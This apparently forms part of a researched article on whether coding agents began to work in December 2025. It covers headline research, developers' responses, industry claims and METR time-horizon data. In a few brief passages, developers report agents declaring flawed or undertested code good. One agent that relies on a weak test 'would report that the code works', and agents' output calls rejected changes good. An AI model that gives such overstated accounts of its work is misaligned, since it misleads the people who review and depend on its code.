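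In a headline of average length, about 15 words, each negative word raised the click rate by 2.3% and each positive word lowered it by 1.0%. These changes are relative to a low base rate, since people clicked on an average headline 1.39% of the time. One more negative word would add about 32 clicks for every 100,000 times the site showed the headline. Other differences in wording could matter far more. In one test, a headline with "crushed" had a click rate of 1.10% and another with "troubling" had 0.66%, although the researchers' dictionary counts both words as negative.

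The effect of negative words was strongest for stories about government and the economy, which probably include stories about AI and jobs. But the researchers had also predicted that words associated with fear would attract clicks, and those words slightly reduced clicks instead. Sadness increased clicks, and the result for anger was unclear. It is therefore uncertain whether a frightening headline about jobs gets more clicks than a calm one. Upworthy was also an odd site to study, because it used clickbait while presenting itself as a source of positive news.

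Matias (2024), who helped publish the Upworthy archive, later explained that 22% of its tests may not have assigned headlines to visitors at random. The likely cause was a cache that showed every visitor the same stored page until that page expired. Robertson and colleagues repeated their analysis without the doubtful tests and got nearly identical results.

Matias also summarises a study by Gligorić and colleagues of 24,333 pairs of Upworthy headlines, which found that words such as "I" and "me" increased clicks. Longer headlines also got more clicks. On this evidence, an editor who cared only about clicks would have kept the translator's "I" and had no reason to cut her hedges. Wanting clicks may help explain why a description becomes a warning, but it doesn't explain the other changes well.

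### How many people open the article?

On average, visitors clicked an Upworthy headline 1.39% of the times it was shown. Many visitors probably never noticed the headline, so the share of showings without a click doesn't measure how many people read only the headline.

People also share links without opening them. *Sharing without clicking on news in social media* (Sundar et al., 2024), which Penn State summarised, analysed more than 35 million links that Facebook users in the United States shared between 2017 and 2020, each with more than 100 shares. In about 75% of shares, the user had not clicked the link. The researchers sorted 8,000 links by hand as political or non-political and trained a program on them to classify the rest. People shared political links without clicking more often than non-political ones, especially when the link matched their own politics. Fact-checkers had rated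 2,969 of the links false, and users shared these more than 41 million times without opening them.

The 75% figure is a proportion of shares, and most people who see a link don't share it. Dolan (2024), in *Study finds 75% of Facebook shares are made without reading the content*, adds that the researchers had only aggregate data and could not follow individual users. Someone who already knew the article and shared it again would count as sharing without a click. The figure might also be lower for a story about programming, since such stories are usually less political.

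Bad news also seems to be shared more. *Negative online news articles are shared more to social media*, an analysis of 95,282 articles and 579 million posts, found that users were 1.91 times more likely to share links to negative articles. This difference is far bigger than the one Robertson and colleagues found for clicks, but it doesn't isolate the effect of wording. Upworthy tested several headlines on the same story, whereas negative and positive articles usually report different events.

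### What do readers remember?

Ecker, Lewandowsky and colleagues (2014), in *The Effects of Subtle Misinformation in News Headlines*, tested people who did read the article. Pacific Standard's *Poorly Chosen Headlines Can Hurt Your Memory* describes the first experiment, in which 51 students at the University of Western Australia read invented news stories. One story reported that burglaries had risen slightly in the short term but fallen by more over the long term. Half the students saw a headline about the downward trend, and the other half saw "Number of Burglaries Going Up". In a quiz about the stories, students who saw accurate headlines scored 58% on average, and those who saw misleading ones scored 46%.

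Both groups had read the same text, and the misleading headline wasn't false. Ecker and colleagues say the groups differed because a headline pushes readers towards one interpretation from the start, and readers then find it hard to correct their memory when the text disagrees.

In the second experiment, 47 students read invented crime reports with a photograph of one of the people involved. When the headline was about the criminal but the photograph showed a victim or someone else on the side of the law, students rated the photograph less favourably. However, the researchers found no effect on memory when they used opinion pieces instead of news stories.

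This is the closest research to the NewsX case, in which a fairly careful news article appeared under a wrong headline. But the text about burglaries partly supported its misleading headline, while nothing Amin quoted from Karpathy predicts that agents will replace engineers. Some readers might notice such a large gap and distrust the headline, while others might be misled more badly than the students were. Programmers might also be somewhat protected from the headline because they know more about programming than most students know about burglary rates.

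*Can AI Debias the News?* (2026), a newer experiment, used headlines alone to test whether language models could reword strongly partisan headlines so that people on the other side would be more receptive. The rewording made conservative readers more receptive and didn't backfire among liberal ones. The paper warns that a new headline may change people's judgement because they have no article to check it against, and that the effect may be weaker when they do. The burglary quiz suggests that a full article doesn't always remove a headline's effect.

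Headlines can also affect what people search for next. In *The Power of Framing* (Poudel, Milkowski and Weninger, 2025), participants searched for news, chose from a set of headlines with a particular framing, and searched again. The new searches matched the chosen headlines less closely when the headlines stressed conflict or strategy. Headlines about a single event led to more concrete searches than headlines about a general trend. Some of the influence carried over to later searches, but it was modest and faded. A headline may therefore influence the searches a reader uses to check it.

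### Is AI news unusually alarming?

*The Many Morals of AI* (Piper and Pearman, 2026) covers 12,924 English-language articles from 12 news organisations in North America, China, India and the Middle East. About 8,900 were about AI, and the rest were for comparison. Two language models labelled each article's tone and extracted its moral, the lesson a reader would take from it. An estimated 33.1% of the North American AI articles were negative, compared with 12.8% to 14.7% in the other regions.

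But 40.8% of the North American comparison articles on other subjects were also negative, so coverage of AI was slightly less negative than the rest of the news. Cautionary morals were 15.1 percentage points more common in North American AI stories than in those from elsewhere. Adjusting for the difference in tone reduced the gap to 5.0 points.

The NewsX headline was more alarming than this study would lead one to expect from an Indian channel. The comparison is rough, because Piper and Pearman judged whole articles and their data end in September 2024, before Karpathy changed his mind about agents.

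Other research also finds less alarm than the NewsX headline might suggest. *Disappointment or hype?* found that three leading US dailies covered AI cautiously and wrote more about its current uses than about speculative futures. *The guarded engagement loop* summarises a global study in which most AI headlines were neutral, though negative ones outnumbered positive ones. *Framing artificial intelligence in Chilean digital press* reports that coverage in Chile moved from concern to optimism after the launch of ChatGPT.

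The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* describes a study of newspapers in the United States, the Netherlands and Brazil, which found a recurring story in which AI's impact is unavoidable but its course is uncertain. Karpathy's "that era is over" fits the idea of unavoidable impact well, while his answers about jobs, with their "may" and "right now", fit the uncertainty about its course.

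### Do such stories make people more afraid?

Many Americans expect AI to cost jobs, whether or not they have read about Karpathy. *Seven In 10 Americans Expect AI To Cost Jobs, Pew Finds* (Coats, 2026) reports that 71% of Americans do, the third-highest figure among 37 countries. In Quinnipiac University polls, the share who thought AI would reduce job opportunities rose from 56% in April 2025 to 70% in March 2026. TechEquity, which campaigns on technology and the economy, quotes those polls in *AI & Jobs* and argues that the direst predictions get the most attention. It read 28 of the studies that news and opinion articles cite most often, and only 13 found that AI was causing, or would cause, significant job displacement.

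The rise in the polls can't show what effect the headlines had, because people were also reacting to a year of new AI products and other news. Experiments can isolate the effect of headlines, but their results are mixed. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines and opening lines about AI as a threat to humanity, others read about its immediate harms or benefits, and a control group read none. The headlines about catastrophe raised people's rating of AI's capacity to cause one by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They had no consistent effect on worries about immediate harms, and job losses remained among the top concerns. Headlines can evidently increase the fear they describe, at least for a few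 minutes, but headlines about job losses may have less effect on people who already worry about their jobs.

Another experiment tested whether people worry more when the threat is closer. UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* describes a March 2024 survey in which participants read that experts expected AI to threaten many jobs, including those of software engineers. The date given was 2026, 2030 or 2060, and a control group saw no date. Participants given an early date were not significantly more alarmed than those given a distant one. Anil Menon, one of the researchers, called Americans' beliefs about automation "stubborn". The Quinnipiac polls suggest that those beliefs changed over the following two years, so one short text may be a poor test of how months of coverage can affect people.

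*Media Framing Moderates Risk-Benefit Perceptions and Value Tradeoffs in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2026) compared favourable and unfavourable news articles about workplace robots, focusing on autonomy, safety or job security. The framing strongly affected how participants rated the articles. This result confirms that they noticed the slant, but it doesn't show that the slant changed how much they feared for their jobs.

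Computer science students are closer to the people the Karpathy headlines were about. In *Job Anxiety in Post-Secondary Computer Science Students Caused by Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 23 of 28 students rated their stress about AI and their careers at 4 or more out of 7, but 12 of the 23 chose exactly 4, the middle of the scale. One student had wanted to be a developer but mentioned news that big technology companies were replacing developers with AI. Another thought AI made too many mistakes to be a serious threat. The sample is tiny, and the student who mentioned the news may have had other reasons to worry.

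A trial registered as *The Effects of Artificial Intelligence on Career Choice* examines whether such worries change what people decide to study. It gives randomly chosen participants different information about AI's possible effects on work, or about the AI exposure of the fields they are considering, much as Karpathy's job chart showed the exposure of occupations. The trial runs until 31 December 2026.

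## How did developers and the industry respond?

Programmers mostly argued about whether Karpathy's account of December matched their own experience. Several well-known developers had noticed the same change. Others said that agents had barely improved at their kind of work, or that the time they saved on writing code went into checking and repairing it.

Much of this argument took place in replies on X and on Hacker News, where a thread about his January notes, *A few random notes from Claude coding* (bigwheels, 2026), drew 847 comments. People who love or hate coding agents have more reason to comment than people who find them moderately useful, and nobody checks what commenters say about their jobs. The threads show which arguments programmers made, but not how many programmers agreed.

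### Developers who saw the same change

David Heinemeier Hansson, who created Ruby on Rails, a popular framework for building websites, called the change brought by coding agents the fastest in his 40 years with computers. He had only recently changed his mind about them. The programmer Thorsten Ball recalls that Heinemeier Hansson told him in an interview that he didn't believe the hype and that agents couldn't write code he liked. About six weeks later, Heinemeier Hansson was telling his employees how to use them.

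By the summer of 2026, he had dated the change to 24 November 2025, saying in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for DHH* (his initials) that it came with Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5. He thinks he first tried the model two days later, on a couple of tasks, and he found the code "uncannily close to what I would've written".

Willison wrote in March of a "November 2025 inflection point when coding agents got really good". His example was Tobias Lütke, the head of Shopify, whose public code contributions picked up in December, January and February. The contributions show that Lütke was coding more, but they don't measure what the code was worth.

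Karpathy dated the change to December and they dated it to November, but they were probably describing the same change. Heinemeier Hansson had heard from Shopify and other large companies that employees tried the new agents over the Christmas break, when they finally had time. Karpathy had also been on a break. Some people may therefore have dated the change to when they had time to try the agents.

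Karpathy credited better models for the improvement in coding agents, while Heinemeier Hansson (2026), in *Promoting AI agents*, a post of 7 January, gave more credit to the tools around the models, which let an agent control a terminal, run tests and search the web. In the summer he said he didn't know whether Opus 4.5 was much smarter than Opus 4. If he is right about the tools, a programmer who let a model run the tests could have had very different results from one who pasted code from a chat window using the same model.

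The change looked more gradual to some of the people who welcomed it. In the thread that bigwheels opened, shawabawa3 compared it to the boiling frog. He had started by copying code out of ChatGPT, moved on to agents, and "suddenly I realise I barely hand code anymore". Karpathy had written in February that the earlier tools "basically didn't work", but in the spring he also described them more kindly. Dubach, in *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook*, quotes him as calling them "kind of helpful" until late 2025.

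Another commenter, Macha, had found each generation of tools since 2023 disappointing or only narrowly useful, while other people kept announcing that AI coding was now really good. In early 2026 he could finally describe a feature, let an agent write it, review the code and ask for corrections. But he understood why people ignored "it works now" when they were hearing it for the sixth time. Karpathy's claim sounded like several earlier ones that were wrong, so people had reason to doubt it even if it was right.

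### Objections from daily work

Daniel Ost objected that code no person wrote is slow to debug, and put the slowdown at "3x", but he gave no measurement. His reasoning is plausible, because someone who writes a function usually remembers why it works as it does, and someone who accepted it from an agent may have to work that out while customers are waiting. But programmers often debug code written by colleagues who left years ago. A fair comparison would include that code and let the programmer use an agent to find the fault.

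Macha said his colleagues would put a request into Claude or Cursor and ship the result once it passed the existing tests, "without much understanding". He said they had tested their code more and were better prepared to support it when they had written it themselves. He now spent a fair amount of time dealing with their changes.

The best example of this problem comes from Heinemeier Hansson, one of the strongest supporters of agents. His company, 37signals, makes the project-management software Basecamp and the email service HEY. Around February, it let designers use agents to add features to Basecamp directly. He told the Lex Fridman Podcast that each change could perhaps be justified by itself, but together they "destroyed the architecture of the system", and programmers had to clean it up by hand. He said things were quite different by the summer, though both products were still "surprisingly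 tricky to fully accelerate with agents".

Over the same summer he released a new version of Omarchy, his Linux operating system, without writing any of its code by hand. He thinks the difference comes mostly from the number of people involved. In a company, a product manager, several designers and a few executives all want a say, and writing the code rarely holds them up. On Omarchy he could tell the agents what he wanted without consulting anyone. Karpathy also mostly worked alone, so his experience may not apply to a team of forty.

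The Pragmatic Engineer, a newsletter about the software industry, collected similar complaints from people who build tools for programmers. Dax Raad, who created the coding agent OpenCode, warned that agents lower teams' standards for what they ship and discourage them from cleaning up old code, and said that agents don't make teams faster. The chief technology officer of Sentry, whose product tracks software errors, said that AI makes it easier to start a project but produces bloated code that slows the work later.

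The newsletter's author began looking into the subject because Claude's own website regularly lost text he had typed. The bug is embarrassing for a company that sells a coding agent, but it isn't enough to show that AI-written code was the cause, because websites lost people's text long before AI wrote any code.

Rafał Kobyliński objected that his results on production interfaces, networking and concurrency had barely improved. Concurrency means running several operations at once, and its faults often depend on timing. For example, two customers could both buy the last concert ticket if they ordered in the same fraction of a second. A test that makes one purchase at a time would miss this bug, so an agent relying on that test would report that the code works.

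Game developers raised a related problem under bigwheels' post. Madmallard doubted that anyone could write success criteria in advance for something as visual as a game. Others pointed out that many games keep much of their logic in diagrams, which the AI tools of the time handled badly.

Karpathy had also said that agents work best on well-specified tasks with testable results, so these objections don't directly contradict him. The disagreement is about how much of professional programming fits that description. His own projects fit it unusually well, especially autoresearch, which keeps or discards each change based on a single number.

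The argument Karpathy accepted most openly was that nobody can outsource understanding. The line he repeated at Sequoia came from a 4 February post by kache, and on 30 April Karpathy (2026) shared it as a quote "I've been citing a lot recently". This argument limits his own advice. He wanted to run more agents for longer and remove himself as the bottleneck, but if he still has to understand what they produce, his reading speed remains a bottleneck however fast they write.

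Leandro Alvarenga raised concerns about credentials and auditing. For his camera dashboard, Karpathy had given an agent the username and password of a computer in his home. A company that did this with a server that held customer data would need to restrict what the agent could reach and record everything it did. Better models won't resolve this objection, because the agent would still have the password even if its code were perfect.

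### When is it a "skill issue"?

Karpathy replied that Kobyliński might be "holding it wrong". The phrase dates from 2010, when Steve Jobs advised an iPhone owner with poor reception to avoid holding the phone in a certain way. People now mostly use it to mock companies that blame their customers, so Karpathy may have been half joking. But the argument is the same as in "skill issue", that the agent can do the work and the user hasn't yet learned how to get it done.

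Armin Ronacher, who created the widely used Python web framework Flask, writes in his 18 January essay *Agent Psychosis* that the way people prompt an agent dramatically changes what it produces. In his experience, good results require a person to supply context, weigh the trade-offs and use their own knowledge. He has watched people give unclear instructions, swear at the machine or push it towards a badly defined goal, with little concern for the state of the code.

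Changing one thing at a time can show whether the developer's skill was the problem. Suppose an agent breaks the payment page while adding a discount to an online shop. If a colleague gives the same agent the same job along with a test for payments, and the agent succeeds, the failure was at least partly a skill issue.

Blaming failures on users' lack of skill becomes worthless as an explanation when people apply it to every failure, because then nothing can count against the agent. In the thread on the January notes, crystal_revenge wrote that all the AI-written code he had to review for real products was buggy, often in subtle ways that took a while to appear. He complained that people on Hacker News told him this was because "your co-workers don't know how to AI right".

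Karpathy's January notes are evidence against such a sweeping claim. He listed faults such as wrong assumptions, bloated code and the removal of comments the model didn't understand. He wrote that they persisted "despite a few simple attempts to fix it via instructions" in the file Claude Code reads for standing instructions. Few people know more about language models than he does. Someone could reply that his attempts were too simple, but they could say that no matter how many attempts he made.

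Some failures are hard to blame on the user. In *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding*, Luu describes asking OpenAI's Codex in mid-2025 to find which change, between two dates, had introduced a bug. Luu had stated the dates clearly, but Codex immediately named a change made after the second one, which couldn't be right. This happened before the shift Karpathy described, and Luu has since become a heavy user. He still finds that agents do things you would fire a person for, and jokes that he responds by starting a thousand more of them.

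By the time agents were improving nanochat, Karpathy had both newer models and a better way of using them, so his history with the project doesn't clearly support either explanation over the other.

Karpathy was also more tentative on No Priors than the slogan suggests. "To a large extent you feel like it's a skill issue", he said, describing how failure feels to someone keen to make the tools work. That attitude is sensible for a person with time to experiment, but a company deciding whether to rely on agents needs to know how often they succeed when its current staff use them.

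A fair test would define the task and the standard of success first, then give the task to people who already use agents well. If nine out of ten of them succeed where most beginners fail, training would probably help. If only one succeeds, the task is possible, but most companies would be right to treat it as beyond the tool for now.

One sceptic, Grimblewald, described something close to such a test in a reply to jawerty in *Is anyone here also developing "perpetual AI psychosis" like Karpathy?* He said he asked each new model to match a Microsoft program that joins photographs into a panorama. Researchers have published the necessary methods. Microsoft's program took less than a minute, while the AI-written versions could take more than 30 minutes and produced worse pictures. He didn't post his prompts, so nobody could check whether he was using the models badly, but others could at least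 try the same task.

Sceptics, too, can make their position impossible to refute. Under bigwheels' post, audience_mem complained that people who demand proof will "always pick it apart". Willison, posting as simonw, had described using his phone on a train to get code built the way he wanted. When someone asked whether he had verified each line, he said he had looked closely enough to rule out architectural mistakes and "nasty gotchas". That is a reasonable standard, and many teams ask for no more when they review a colleague's work. Sceptics who demand line-by-line checking of AI code should say whether they hold human code to the same standard.

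### "What exactly is he actually building?"

The commenter hollowturtle wanted to know which project had led Karpathy to the strong conclusions in his January notes. Another commenter, simianwords, replied that the answer was easy to find, but hollowturtle already knew Karpathy's work and had followed almost all of his tutorials. No one in bigwheels' thread identified the project.

The question was fair in January. Karpathy eventually showed people the camera dashboard and autoresearch, though neither is the kind of software that many of the sceptics maintain.

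Commenters in the same thread also responded to Karpathy's remark that he was slowly losing the ability to write code by hand. The Decoder reports that he is not too worried because he thinks writing code and judging it are different abilities, so a person can still review code well. A programmer with 35 years of experience wrote that he had noticed the same decline in himself and that it bothered him. Another compared it to chess, where he gets rusty after months away and recovers with practice. The commenter ares623 objected that Karpathy can safely let his skills fade, but his followers may not be able to. This objection would stand even if Karpathy is right about reviewing, since an employer may test whether an applicant can write code without help.

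jawerty's thread appeared in late March, after the podcast, and was much smaller, with 32 points against 911 for the one about the notes. Its harshest comment about Karpathy's background came from moomoo11, who called him "a theoretical guy" and doubted that he had ever built and scaled real systems. This goes too far. At Tesla he led the computer vision team for Autopilot, which ran in customers' cars on public roads.

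Still, training a vision system is different from maintaining a ten-year-old payroll program, and that difference matters more than whether Karpathy counts as a practical person. NewsX cited his career to support a claim he hadn't made, and moomoo11 used it to dismiss what he did say. His job titles are poor evidence of how well an agent handles old code, and the projects he tried agents on are better evidence.

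### Addiction and exhaustion

Jawerty asked whether other people felt what Karpathy called psychosis, or were at least more "stressed, frazzled, whatever". Some did. One worried that the opportunity would pass before he made the most of it. Another stuck to the cheapest subscriptions because running out of tokens forced him to read a book or go to the gym. Al_borland said he would fire any assistant that made him work longer hours and sleep only four hours a night.

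Ronacher's essay describes similar behaviour, but it isn't a response to Karpathy, who used the word on the podcast two months later. Ronacher was writing from his own experience with coding agents. In his review of the year, Ronacher (2025) recalled announcing in June that he now used Claude Code "almost entirely hands-off". In the essay he says he barely slept when he first got hooked, spent two months prompting far too much, and built many tools that he hardly used.

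Ronacher's main concern is how agent use affects other people. Volunteers maintain many of the shared projects that other software depends on, and anyone can send them a proposed change. A contributor with an agent can produce a proposal in a minute, but Ronacher says an honest review may take an hour. When a maintainer rejects a proposal, the contributor is often confused, because they were trying to help and their agent's output had described the code as good.

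Ronacher also thinks that people who only talk to other enthusiasts lose any outside check on their work. His example is Beads, a tool by the veteran engineer Steve Yegge that tracks tasks for agents. It has 240,000 lines of code, and Ronacher calls the quality abysmal. He has a similar complaint about a web browser that agents built in a week for the company Cursor. He found it very impressive as a demonstration but hopes nobody will ever use it.

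Ronacher's attitude to using tokens is almost the opposite of that of Karpathy, who felt nervous when he had some left over. Ronacher prepared a session well enough to convert one of his programs to another language with only 2.2 million tokens, and he thinks it is wasteful to leave agents running in endless loops. He adds that AI companies are almost certainly selling tokens below cost, so habits that make sense on a discounted plan may stop making sense if prices rise.

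He doesn't conclude that people should stop using agents, which he calls "a huge productivity boost" but also "massive slop machines if you turn off your brain" (slop is the usual insult for careless AI output). Karpathy could probably agree with both points, since he had himself predicted a flood of low-quality code.

Bloomberg reported on 26 February that agents such as Claude Code were fuelling a "productivity panic" in the technology industry. Hacker News readers discussed the report on 21 March, the day after the podcast, in a thread started by muzz (2026), *Claude Code and the Great Productivity Panic of 2026*. PeterStuer wrote that ten hours of traditional coding left him with a pleasant buzz, while three hours with agents left him mentally exhausted by the number of decisions. Others compared working with agents to gambling or scrolling through short videos, because people with six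 or seven agents keep switching between unrelated tasks.

Not everyone in the thread felt this way. Bayareapsycho used AI only to write code faster and to find what had broken, and said it made his work less tiring. He called running many agents at once "kind of dumb". Another commenter thought much of the exhaustion came from letting agents improvise, and had reduced it by giving them tested procedures for routine jobs. These comments suggest that the strain comes less from using an agent than from running several at once, which Karpathy was urging people to try.

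Heinemeier Hansson later said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that decades of progress had happened in nine months. He turned Karpathy's word against people who failed to recognise this, calling their failure "the psychosis".

### Industry voices and what they sell

Karpathy was far from the first to say he had stopped typing code. In January, Fortune (2026) had reported that engineers at Anthropic and OpenAI said AI wrote all of their code. One of them, Claude Code creator Boris Cherny, said he enjoyed his daily work more than ever because Claude did the tedious parts.

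Cherny's predictions about jobs went further than Karpathy's. *‘It’s going to be painful for a lot of people’* (Munis, 2026), a Fortune article published the day before Karpathy's February post, quotes Cherny as predicting that everyone would code by the end of 2026. "The title software engineer is going to start to go away", he said, and "builder" would replace it. He said engineers still had to understand the underlying principles, but "in a year or two, it's not going ...". In April, Karpathy was still telling people that they couldn't outsource their understanding.

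Fortune wrote in its headline that software engineers "could go extinct this year". But Cherny had talked about a job title disappearing and more people writing software, though he expected the change to be painful for many. He still checked the code Claude wrote for him and didn't think anyone could be "totally hands-off" yet, especially with software that many people use.

Nolan's Fortune article of 13 February collected more such statements. Gustav Söderström, Spotify's co-chief executive, told investors on an earnings call that the company's best developers "have not written a single line of code since December". He said they could ask Claude for a fix from their phones on the way to work and approve it before they arrived. He also said that Spotify had shipped more than 50 new features in 2025 using these methods, but nearly all of that year came before the developers stopped writing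 code, so the feature count can't be used to judge the effect of stopping.

Nolan also describes an essay by Matt Shumer, who runs the AI company OthersideAI. Shumer wrote that he could describe the software he wanted and walk away while AI wrote and tested tens of thousands of lines of code. He thought AI might disrupt jobs more than the pandemic had. Gary Marcus, a New York University professor and frequent critic of the AI industry, called the essay "weaponized hype" and noted that Shumer gave no data showing that AI could write complex apps without errors. Nolan herself reported that developers at leading companies had largely stopped writing code line by line but hadn't stopped building software, which is close to what Karpathy wrote twelve days later.

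Several of these people work for companies that sell coding agents. Anthropic sells Claude Code, and OpenAI sells Codex. Their engineers have very good access to the tools and may be describing their work accurately, but their employers benefit when other companies believe them. Anthropic had told Fortune that AI wrote 70% to 90% of the company's code, so Cherny's 100% was high even for Anthropic. Spotify only buys Claude Code, though a chief executive also has reasons to sound efficient to shareholders. Heinemeier Hansson, whose company sells Basecamp and HEY, had no coding agent to sell, and neither did Karpathy until he joined Anthropic in May.

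For an article published in the New York Times Magazine in March, Clive Thompson spoke to more than 70 developers, some of them at Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Apple. The developers included Anil Dash (2026), a technology writer who argues in *What do coders do after AI?* that AI is changing both the economics of making software and who holds power over it. Willison (2026), whom Thompson also interviewed and quoted, praises the article in a blog post, *Coding After Coders*. He says that the developers were generally optimistic and that Thompson mentions the possibility that cheaper software will increase demand for it.

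Seventy interviews are far better evidence than a few posts on X, but a journalist chose whom to interview, and employees may not speak freely about something their company is promoting. An Apple engineer told Thompson that writing code by hand can be fun and fulfilling, and that having a computer do it "strips you of that". He asked Thompson not to name him because he feared trouble for criticising Apple's embrace of AI. Willison took this as a sign that companies may be suppressing an unknown number of similar views.

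The engineer's complaint would still hold if agents worked perfectly. In his January notes, Karpathy had predicted that agents would divide programmers who mainly liked writing code from those who mainly liked building things. The developer Les Orchard, whom Willison quotes, makes the same distinction and says it went unnoticed before because both kinds of programmer sat next to each other, used the same tools and shipped the same products.

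Under bigwheels' post, jimbokun found it odd to use "builders" both for people who direct agents and for traditional developers. He argued that directing agents is a management job and has little in common with what software developers used to do. Elsewhere in the thread, atonse wrote that he had never enjoyed management as much as solving problems directly.

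## Did coding agents start to work in December 2025?

The evidence best fits a version of Karpathy's claim in which the models improved steadily and became good enough to be worth using around December. The Christmas holidays probably explain why so many people remember that month, because they gave programmers time to try agents and notice what they could do. The model those people praise most had come out in November. The models may also have improved abruptly, but the measurements are too imprecise to show it.

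### Why steady progress can feel sudden

The example of a 50-step task that one uncorrected mistake ruins can also show when an agent becomes worth using. Suppose three successive models get each step right 95%, 98% and 99.5% of the time. A model that gets each step right with probability p finishes a task of n steps with probability pⁿ. Suppose also that the task takes a programmer an hour by hand, and that instructing an agent and checking its work takes half an hour. If the agent fails, the programmer still has to do the task by hand.

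| Success per step | Finishes a 5-step task | Finishes a 50-step task | Programmer's average time on the 50-step task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 77% | 8% | 85 minutes |
| 98% | 90% | 36% | 68 minutes |
| 99.5% | 98% | 78% | 43 minutes |

On short tasks the three models look fairly similar. On the long task, the programmer would lose time with the first two and save 17 minutes with the third. The programmer breaks even when the agent succeeds half the time. A colleague who takes 45 minutes to instruct and check the agent would need it to succeed three times out of four, and would probably say that agents started to work later.

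An agent's failures also tend to cluster in certain tasks. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page by METR, a research nonprofit that tests AI agents, gives the example of GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. On tasks that took a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A new model may therefore succeed at a group of tasks that earlier models always failed. A programmer who mostly does that kind of work would see a much bigger change than the average score shows.

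### The models of late 2025

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 on 24 November, the same day AWS published *Claude Opus 4.5 now available in Amazon Bedrock* (2025). OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December, according to its *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025), and the coding version a week later. *November Inflection* (2026), an article on Martin Fowler's website, wrongly dates GPT-5.2 to November as well.

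OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2‑Codex* (2025) says that the coding version of GPT‑5.2 was better at long tasks because of "context compaction", which means shortening the text that builds up as an agent works. This improvement is close to what Karpathy called long-term coherence. It came partly from how the model and its harness handled long tasks, so it might not show up in tests made of short ones.

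Opus 4.5 did slightly better than earlier models on SWE-bench Verified, the usual coding test, which measures how well models fix real faults reported in open-source projects. *Anthropic Rolls Out Claude Opus 4.5* (Kanchwala, 2025) reported that it scored 80.9%, against 77.9% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and 77.2% for Anthropic's own Sonnet 4.5. It failed about one-sixth fewer tasks than Sonnet. On a broader index of ten tests, it only tied with GPT-5.1 and came behind Google's Gemini 3 Pro, according to *Claude Does More With Fewer Tokens*.

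Price may have mattered as much as benchmark scores. Opus 4.5 cost a third as much as the previous Opus, and at medium effort it matched Sonnet's SWE-bench score with 76% fewer output tokens. Programmers who had used Anthropic's best model only occasionally could now use it routinely, which would feel like an improvement even if the model were no more capable than before.

In *Three LLM inflection points in twelve months*, Willison (2026) says he hadn't used Claude Code every day in its first nine months because he had to correct it too often to be sure it saved time. With Opus 4.5, he says, the first result was generally right. In an earlier talk, *2026 in LLMs (so far)*, Willison (2026) gave the threshold explanation, calling Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1 incremental improvements that had crossed "an invisible line".

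### How long a task can they finish?

METR's main measure is the time horizon. Its researchers first estimate how long each of a set of software tasks takes a skilled person, mostly by paying people to do them. They then run a model on the tasks and fit a curve that predicts its chance of success from the task's length. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the predicted chance is 50%.

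People often take this measure for the length of time an agent can work alone, and Metavert's reference page *METR Benchmarking* describes it that way. METR rejects that reading because agents usually finish a task several times faster than a person would. In a January note, one of the measure's main creators at METR (2026) wrote that many people also overstate its precision.

When METR tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November, it estimated a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, which METR called an "on-trend improvement" over GPT-5. Opus 4.5 is harder to judge because METR changed its set of tasks two months later. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives both sets of results:

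| | Old tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 138 minutes | 214 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 289 minutes | 320 minutes |
| Increase | 2.1 times | 1.5 times |
| Increase expected from the trend since 2023 | 1.6 times | 1.8 times |

The last row is calculated from METR's doubling times, 165 days on the old tasks and 131 on the new ones, and the roughly 109 days between the two releases. Opus 4.5 was ahead of the trend on the old tasks and slightly behind it on the new ones. The uncertainty is far larger than either difference. On the new tasks, METR's 95% interval is 170 to 729 minutes for Opus 4.5 and 117 to 480 minutes for GPT-5. A modest leap could easily fit within that uncertainty, but these figures can't prove that one happened.

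In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its calculations. Metavert lists the revised estimates, including the 80% time horizon, the task length at which a model should succeed four times out of five:

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon (95% interval) | 80% time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 hours (2.7–10.4) | 49 minutes |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 5.9 hours (3.3–13.6) | 66 minutes |
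| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12.0 hours (5.3–60.6) | 70 minutes |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 6.4 hours (3.9–11.6) | 90 minutes |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 5.7 hours (3.1–12.8) | 54 minutes |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | April 2026 | 17.4 hours (8.5–55.1) | 3.1 hours |

The 80% figures are closer to what most people mean by "works", and they are much less impressive. METR's first estimate for Opus 4.5 was 27 minutes, about the same as for older models, as The Decoder pointed out in *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. By these estimates, the best agents that December could finish most hour-long jobs, but fewer than nine in ten.

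METR's tasks also suit agents because they are self-contained and have clear instructions, and a program can score most of the results. METR compares the human times to those of a new hire or a freelancer, since someone who already knew the code would be faster. Karpathy said agents work best on roughly this kind of task, so the time horizons test his claim where it is strongest.

### When did people start using agents?

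If everyone had switched to coding agents in December, usage records should show it, but the available figures are limited. METR wrote in February 2026 that Claude Code authored about 4% of commits (saved changes to code) on GitHub. That is a lot for a product one year old, but it can't show when the change happened, because it covers only one agent and there is no earlier figure to compare it with.

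A survey by METR (2026) gives a better idea of timing. It questioned 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers and founders, between February and April 2026. They had been using AI agents for programming for seven months on average, so a typical respondent started around late summer 2025. Half regularly used Claude Code. The sample leans towards enthusiasts and METR's own contacts, and only about 2% of those emailed replied. Even so, many respondents evidently found agents worth using before December.

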